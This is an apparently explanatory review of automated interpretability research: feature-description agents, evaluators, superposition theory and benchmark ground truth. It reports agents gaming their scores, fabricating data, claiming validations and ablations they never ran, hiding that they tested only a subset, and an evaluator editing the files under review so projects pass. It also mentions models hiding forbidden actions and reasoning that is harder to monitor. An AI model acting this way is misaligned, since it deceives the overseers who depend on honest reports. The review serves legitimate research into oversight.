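In a project for the research program SPAR, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's descriptions of 50 features from the small language model Gemma-2-2B and judged 19 of them inadequate. Seven had the wrong scope. Another seven described the inputs that activate a feature, although its main role was to influence the next word. Two were false, and three were unclear or too long.

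They then built an agent to fix these problems. It could write sentences to test a hypothesis, try to find counterexamples, and strengthen or weaken a feature to see how the model's text changed. They also asked human experts in interpretability to describe the same features with similar tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored all the descriptions of 27 features:

| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding score | Average |
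|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The agent failed to beat Delphi, and the experts did much worse than both. Parkhamchuk and Payne do not think the experts misunderstood the features. For one feature, Delphi wrote "The phrase 'so far'" and got a detection score of 97.5%. The expert added that the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Another expert description scored below chance even though the researchers' manual tests had supported it.

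Careful descriptions are harder for a language model to apply because they include exceptions and weak activations. Parkhamchuk and Payne see the results as weak evidence that many features are too messy for any short description to score well. The "so far" example suggests that the scoring is also part of the problem, because a more complete description lost almost 40 points. A stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might have made better use of the experts' details.

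The agent learned to write descriptions that would raise its score. On one feature, it reworded its description 45 times, trying to gain two points, without running another experiment. It rarely tested how a feature affects the model's text, because doing so would not have raised its score. Both the agent and Delphi scored lower than a simple script that tried several ways of writing a description and kept the highest-scoring one.

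Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents another agent for Gemma-2-2B. The agent generates, refines and ranks hypotheses about each feature. The newest agent, DAFI, from Liu, Li and colleagues' *From Input to Output* (2026), describes what activates a feature, what the feature does to the output, and how the two are connected.

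DAFI's input score depends on the network's own activations. A language model reads the description and writes some prompts that should activate the feature and some closely related ones that should not. The score combines the success rates on the two sets:

input score = 2 × Act × Bnd / (Act + Bnd)

Act is the share of the first set that activates the feature, and Bnd is the share of the second set that does not. For the earlier description, "the phrase 'so far'", every prompt with "so far" might activate the feature, which gives Act = 1. But if the related prompts include "thus far" and "to date", some of those will activate it too. If 40% of the related prompts do, Bnd is 0.6 and the score falls to 0.75. This test can therefore penalize the omission that Delphi's detection score missed, but only if the model generates the right related phrases.

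The output score measures whether the description covers the words that become more likely when the researchers strengthen the feature, and subtracts points for words that become less likely. For the functional score, an LLM judge gives a rating from 1 to 5 to the explanation of how the input and output are connected.

| Method | Input score | Output score | Functional score | Tokens per feature |
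|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, an earlier agent | 78.3% | – | – | 0.80 million |
| Token Change | – | 27.8% | – | 0.005 million |
| Claude Code, no budget limit | 94.0% | 54.8% | 4.0 | 13.3 million |
| DAFI | 91.4% | 66.7% | 4.0 | 0.76 million |

Claude Code matched or beat DAFI on two of the three scores but used more than 17 times as many tokens. Its figures come from only 25 features, compared with 100 for the other methods. DAFI's lead over Token Change is less impressive than it looks, because DAFI sees its own scores and can revise its answer for up to ten rounds. This gives it the same incentive that misled the SPAR agent, although a score based on real activations is harder to raise by rewording alone.

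Liu and colleagues also found that a feature's inputs and outputs often differ in meaning. For example, one feature responds to words about cats and makes words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely. Inputs and outputs differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features for which DAFI had reliable descriptions of both. For most of these features, then, a description that perfectly predicts activations would still leave out the feature's effect on the output.

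### Checking the agent's work

When there is no trustworthy score for an agent's conclusion, a grader can still check whether the agent's experiments support it. The experience of Goodfire, a company that uses agents for interpretability research, suggests that they need this kind of supervision. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) points out that research has no equivalent of the tests programmers run to see whether software works. The company found its agents too optimistic. Some invented data when they could not get the real dataset, described weak results as meaningful, or accepted a perfect score that came from a bug.

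Agents were also useful at times. Goodfire gave one agent a model trained on DNA and asked it to find interesting features. The agent found a feature that responds to the genes for ribosomal RNA, which is part of the cell's protein-making machinery. Human researchers had already reported this feature.

Some failures are easy to miss in an agent's written report. In the 2025 talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan described an agent that claimed to have validated its circuit, but its code only checked whether each component was on a list the agent itself had supplied. In *MechEvalAgent*, Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) also found agents that reported ablations their code never ran.

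In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an evaluator that reads a project's report and runs its code. It uses Claude Code to answer yes-or-no questions about whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether a second agent can reproduce the results, and whether the findings hold for new inputs or another model. They tried it on 30 projects. Agents had repeated published research in ten of them and studied open questions in another ten, and people had done the last ten.

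One agent that repeated the IOI study wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. The agent had tested its circuit by measuring how much of the network's preference for the right name the circuit preserved on its own. A good circuit would preserve nearly all of it, but this one scored −4.2%, meaning it slightly preferred the wrong name. The agent may have repeated the conclusion it remembered from the original paper.

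In another project, an agent claimed to have found the circuit a model uses for unanswerable questions, but removing that circuit did less damage than removing random components. A third agent tested its circuit on only the first 20 examples and did not mention this. MechEvalAgent discovered the problem because it got 0.72 on the full dataset instead of 0.66.

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, including projects by people. Some of the checks are minor, such as one that penalizes unnecessary repetition in the code, so the failure rate is less serious than it sounds.

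Human experts answered the same questions and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 others, and its answers agreed with the experts' more than 80% of the time. Agreement fell to about 45% for versions that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. Those versions were less thorough and tended to fail too many projects.

Some of the 51 extra failures may be false alarms. Bai and colleagues ran the evaluator three times and counted a failure if it appeared in any run, while only one expert reviewed each project. The experts rated the evaluator's judgments above 4.7 out of 5, but they rated only one of the three runs, and they all co-wrote the paper.

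The evaluator also needs supervision. In early tests, it sometimes edited the files it was checking so that a project would pass, even though its instructions forbade this. The researchers then restricted its access to the files and tracked every change.

A project can pass all these checks and still reach the wrong explanation. In the addition circuit, anyone could reproduce the logit-lens results that suggest MLP layer 29 helps produce the answer. An agent that drew this conclusion would have faked nothing in its code, and its result would be repeatable. To see the mistake, a reviewer would have to know that the logit lens cannot show causation, or remove the layer.

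## Why success on built circuits may not carry over

Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse on the ten components in Llama-3-8B than on AgenticInterpBench. In theory, such gaps are likely because built networks lack several properties that make trained networks hard to explain.

### What an easy test can show

Gupta and colleagues treat failure on InterpBench as a sign that a method will fail on large models too. That inference is weaker if built networks have difficulties of their own, such as the very small gradients in the SIIT networks. An agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to the network, as GPT-5.4 often did when its code crashed. An agent's general knowledge may also help it more with a language model than with a toy network. Claude Opus 4.1 guessed much of the entity tracking circuit from the task alone, but such knowledge is little help with a network that multiplies every number in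 a list by the list's length.

Failing an easy test on built circuits is stronger evidence against a method if good methods rarely fail because of artifacts in those circuits. Suppose a method that works on large models has a 10% chance of failing the test, and a method that doesn't work has a 60% chance. A bad method is then six times as likely to fail as a good one. If artifacts raise the good method's chance of failing to 40%, the bad method is only 1.5 times as likely to fail, so a failure is weak evidence. A pass is weak evidence in both cases, because 40% of bad methods pass too.

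Researchers can look for artifacts by running the same method on networks built in different ways. If a method fails on a Tracr network, an SIIT network and a small trained network that people have already reverse-engineered, a quirk of one construction is unlikely to explain all three failures.

### Three features in two dimensions

A Tracr network gives every feature its own dimension, and an SIIT network has too few features to need to share. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory and the evidence, describe a very small example of sharing. It stores three features in two dimensions, along directions at 120° to each other:

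w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

If the features have values f₁, f₂ and f₃, the network stores the single vector h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃. A later layer reads feature 1 by taking the dot product of h and w₁:

reading of feature 1 = f₁ − f₂/2 − f₃/2

Each of the other features, when active, subtracts half its value from the reading. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes some of this interference:

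| Active features | Readings of features 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are exact when only one feature is active. When all three are equally active, the features cancel out, and no later layer could distinguish the result from an input with no active features. The arrangement works if features are rarely active together. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active 30% of the time, about a third do.

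Now suppose an investigator intervenes on the two neurons that hold h. The first neuron's value is the same as the reading of feature 1, so an answer key with one role per neuron would probably say that it stores feature 1. The results of interventions would not fit that key:

| Active features | Intervention on the first neuron | Expected from the key | Actual readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
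| 2 | Set to 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 3/4, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | Set to 0 | 0, 1/2, 0 | 0, 3/4, 0 |
| 1 | Swap in its value from an input with only feature 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1/4, 1/4 |

In the second row, removing the neuron raises the reading of feature 2 from 1/2 to 3/4. An agent could conclude that feature 1 suppresses feature 2, although the two only share the neuron. The third row is an interchange intervention, in which the investigator tries to turn feature 1 off by copying the neuron's value from an input without that feature. That value is −1/2, not 0, because feature 2 also contributes to it, and the swap makes features 2 and 3 appear weakly active. The test gives the wrong result even though the investigator is right about where the network stores feature 1.

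The second neuron has no good entry in such a key because its value is proportional to f₂ − f₃, which is positive for one feature and negative for the other.

A key could assign roles to directions instead of neurons. Gupta and colleagues suggest training SIIT networks with circuits mapped to subspaces rather than whole heads, which would help with some polysemantic neurons. Shi and colleagues point out that if a network stores two features at right angles to each other but at 45° to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features, and rotating the axes by 45° separates the features completely. No rotation can separate three features in two dimensions. The first neuron already lies along feature 1's direction, so assigning roles to directions would not remove the errors in the table.

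Some common tools can also miss features that a network stores this way. Suppose a network stores two features in one dimension, one as positive values and the other as negative values. A readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly when the features are rare, but the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. An agent that relied on a linear probe, which looks for a feature with a weighted sum of activations, would underestimate how much the network can recover.

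### Computing with shared neurons

Networks also have to compute new features from the ones they store. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed a network by hand that takes m yes-or-no features and reports for every pair whether both are true. With a separate neuron for each pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. The number of neurons in their design grows only roughly as m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

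Shi and colleagues explain the basic idea. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and computes

ReLU(number of active features it connects to − 1)

A neuron that connects to both a and b outputs 1 when both are active and 0 when only one is. A later layer reads "a and b" by averaging the outputs of all the neurons connected to both. Other active features sometimes make these neurons fire, but averaging keeps the error small if few features are active at once.

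Suppose one of these neurons connects to ten features, and 100 neurons serve each pair. The neuron then takes part in 45 pairs, and removing it changes each answer by about 1%, so it looks useless under ablation. No single role describes it either. A correct explanation would have to describe the neurons as a group, which is impossible with a one-sentence label for each component.

An answer key for such a layer could also be very long. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for a broad class of problems, computing n features takes at least about √(n log n) neurons and n log n parameters, whereas storing n features can take as few as log n neurons. The bound still allows a layer to compute far more features than it has neurons. Shi and colleagues caution that the bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any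 function in a large family, so a network for one particular function may need fewer of both.

These results show what is possible in principle, and some apply only to enormous networks. One of Hänni and colleagues' bounds contains the factor (log₂ m)⁸, which is about 25 billion when m, the number of features, is one million.

Whether training produces such mechanisms seems to depend on details of the setup. Shi and colleagues recount three studies of a network with 50 hidden neurons that has to apply a ReLU to each of 100 rarely active features. Braun and colleagues found that it did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, and concluded that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then traced the advantage to unintended mixing of the features in the target. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

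In the third study, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained on the unmixed task. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the others. When they raised errors to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the network spread its neurons across all the features. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The researchers then moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, and the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested.

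Nobody has measured how much of a large language model works like this. In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, argued that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, which reported a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now attributes the neurons that seemed impossible to interpret to flaws in the architecture of InceptionV1, the standard image classifier in the field's early work. With ordinary improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret.

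If Cammarata is right, answer keys that give each neuron one role are more realistic than the theory suggests. But Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and a neuron can look coherent without being a real unit of the computation. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which the inputs that most strongly activated random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as the inputs that most strongly activated trained neurons.

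### Backups and duplicates

Ablation results are easiest to interpret when only one component does each job. Anders and Garriga-Alonso note that heads 2.2 and 4.11 in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit both attend to the previous token. Language models can also contain backup components, which become active when an investigator interferes with another component.

Suppose a head adds 3 points to the score of the right name. When an investigator removes it, a backup raises its own contribution from 0 to 2.5, so the score falls by only 0.5. Ablation therefore measures only a sixth of the head's normal contribution. The investigator can measure the full 3 points by holding all later components at their original outputs, so that the backup can't respond.

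That does not help when two heads are always active and the network needs only one of them. The investigator has to remove both at once, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. An agent therefore needs a good guess about which heads do the same job, as HyVE had when it removed three heads together in Llama-3-8B.

AgenticInterpBench gives agents little practice at dealing with backup components, because SIIT training discourages such components from forming. An agent that gets into the habit of assuming a component has no role if removing it has no effect will seldom lose points on this benchmark.

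Researchers could deliberately build redundancy into a compiled network. In a network for frac_prevs, two heads could both compute the running fraction, and an MLP layer could output the larger of the two results. The network would still do the task with either head set to zero, but not with both. The answer key would label both heads, so an agent that dismissed them after ablating each one alone would lose points.

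### Explanations that pass the same tests

Even after thorough experiments, several explanations may still fit the results. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough for a computer to enumerate candidate explanations. Its main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

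An exhaustive search of the network found 85 circuits that each compute XOR perfectly on their own. On average, there were about 536 ways to label a circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fit the neurons' activations.

A simple neuron shows how this can happen. Suppose its activation is the sum of the two inputs:

| Inputs | Activation | Label if the cutoff is 0.5 | Label if the cutoff is 1.5 |
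|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron is an OR gate with the lower cutoff and an AND gate with the higher one. "Adds the inputs" describes it better than either, but the search allowed only logic gates, so some of the 536 alternatives probably come from that restriction. The count of 85 circuits may also be too high, because the full network may not rely on a part that can compute XOR on its own.

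Méloux and colleagues took two different formulas for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched the formulas' intermediate steps under every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula. SIIT uses the same kind of intervention to test whether a network follows its intended circuit.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from formulas. Training a network on more gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models are much larger than these networks but also do many more tasks, so it is unclear whether their mechanisms are more or less ambiguous.

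Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that require an explanation to account for every component, including those it leaves out. They also consider the view that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation helps people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This view is reasonable for someone who uses explanations, but a benchmark that compares them with one reference answer has to take alternatives into account.

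### Whether the source program is the only right answer

Anders and Garriga-Alonso are more optimistic about trained networks. They expect that researchers who know which components matter and what each one does can reject wrong descriptions until one true description is left. Their example is a network that adds three numbers, which it might do in one step or two.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and an investigator wants to know whether one component adds the first two or the last two. The investigator runs the network on 1, 2, 3 but replaces the component's output with its output from a run on 10, 20, 30. The network should answer 30 + 3 = 33 if the component adds the first two numbers, and 1 + 50 = 51 if it adds the last two. The experiment rules out one of these accounts. It does not rule out "the network adds three numbers", which is true but less detailed, so a grader has to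 decide how much detail to require.

Interchange interventions cannot distinguish between some programs. The source program for frac_prevs marks each x with a 1 and averages the marks. Another program marks every token that is not an x, averages those marks and subtracts the result from 1. Both give the same predictions for every interchange intervention on the first MLP layer and the attention head, because the intervention copies a component's whole output, however that output encodes the information. In a Tracr network, the weights show which program is implemented, because the compiler writes the 1 for x. In an SIIT network, the encoding is learned in training, so "detects x" and "detects anything but x" are equally good descriptions of the first layer.

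The source program is one correct explanation of a built network, provided the network follows it. Training can make the network stop following the program, as happened when Lindner and colleagues compressed their sorting network.

Sun and Toneva offer a way to decide which answers count as the same. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their method tests this for a pair of networks without anyone having to write an explanation:

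1. Make a variant of the first network by changing only components outside its circuit, so the mechanism stays the same.
2. Check whether the variant's internal activations are closer to those of the first network or the second.
3. Repeat this many times, starting from each network in turn.

If the networks share a mechanism, a variant of one should be closer to the other about half the time, so the score approaches 1. If variants are always closer to their own original, the score is 0.

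On IOI, similarity between models of the same family averaged 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other, while similarity between a GPT-2 model and a Pythia model averaged 0.13. This fits earlier studies that found different IOI circuits in the two families. The method has to start from a known circuit, and it doesn't determine how much two answers must differ before a grader should count them as different. Even Sun and Toneva's four sorting programs were only moderately similar by this measure, although someone who only wanted to know whether a network sorts or counts would accept any of them.

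Another solution is to grade an explanation's predictions instead of its wording. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on six levels, from an activation containing some information about the feature to an explanation predicting the results of interventions not used to develop it. A benchmark could give an agent's description to a second model and have it predict the results of interventions the agent never tried. Explanations that make the same predictions would get the same score, and vague ones would do badly.

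Such a test should include networks with nothing to find, such as those with random weights, because an interpretability agent that confidently explained one would be easy to catch. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to social situations in a dead fish. They report that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. Hänni and colleagues' theory gives one reason for this. According to Shi and colleagues, it shows that suitable random networks already contain readable answers to every "a and b" question, whether or not anything uses them.

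### Test objects between built and trained

Some networks learn their own mechanisms during training but are still simple enough for people to check. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained language models with most of their weights forced to zero. The circuits they found for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with a similar training loss. Removing a circuit's few components severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

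*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which is not the case in dense models.

An agent tested on a model with sparse weights would have to explain a mechanism that nobody designed. The answer key would come from people's analysis of the model, so it would be less certain than a compiler's record, but with so few connections they could check it unusually thoroughly. But sparse weights probably remove much of the difficulty. A neuron with few connections can't take part in many computations at once, so good results on sparse models may not carry over to dense ones either.

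The OpenAI researchers also trained sparse models together with "bridges" to an existing dense model. These linear maps translate activations from one model to the other, so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers still predicts text well. An investigator could explain a feature in the sparse model, translate a change to that feature into the dense model and check whether the expected effect follows. If it did, the explanation would have passed a causal test in an ordinary network. But the dense model might not normally use the same mechanism, because the bridge could activate a pathway that the model seldom uses.

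Small trained networks can also serve as puzzles, where someone trains a network on a simple task and others try to work out its method. The 50-neuron network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim analyzed would suit this purpose, because training produced it, every neuron serves several functions, and researchers have confirmed by intervention how it works. They also rebuilt its weights from a formula with three adjustable numbers, and the resulting loss was within 13% of the trained network's. An agent could attempt the same reconstruction.

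Once people publish a solution, though, it can end up in a model's training data. Retraining with a new random seed gives a new network to solve but may change the solution, as it did for Huang and colleagues' networks that copy strings in reverse. Someone would have to solve each new network before using it as a test.

### Whether complete mechanisms are the right target

All these tests assume that a full account of a mechanism is worth pursuing, and two leading laboratories have moved away from that goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly and measuring progress by experiment.

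Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now favors work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

One reason is urgency, since AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was thinking when it did so. Another is that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also reports that a complete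 account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to get, and that tools for translating internal activity into text are improving but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

These are good reasons to work on other things first, but they don't remove the need for ground truth. Like an interpretability agent, a tool that turns activations into text can produce a fluent sentence about something the model never used. Anthropic's J-lens, for example, lists the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. It estimates how small changes to an activation would affect the output, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens. It groups similar activations, makes a separate estimate for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor results.

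The J++ lens reportedly reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than its predecessors. Measuring this requires knowing what those steps are. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model may first work out "Texas" and then "Austin", or it may have memorized the answer. If evaluators assume the model took the intermediate step when it had memorized the answer, they will penalize a lens for correctly leaving out "Texas".

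Researchers can sometimes grade a tool like this without knowing a model's full mechanism. To grade a monitor that warns of cheating, they mainly need to know whether the model cheated. Grading a claim about why it cheated requires a model in which they know the cause. Compiled toy networks are unsuitable because they have no language for the tool to read. Language models with a known program inserted might work, as long as researchers can confirm that the model uses the program.
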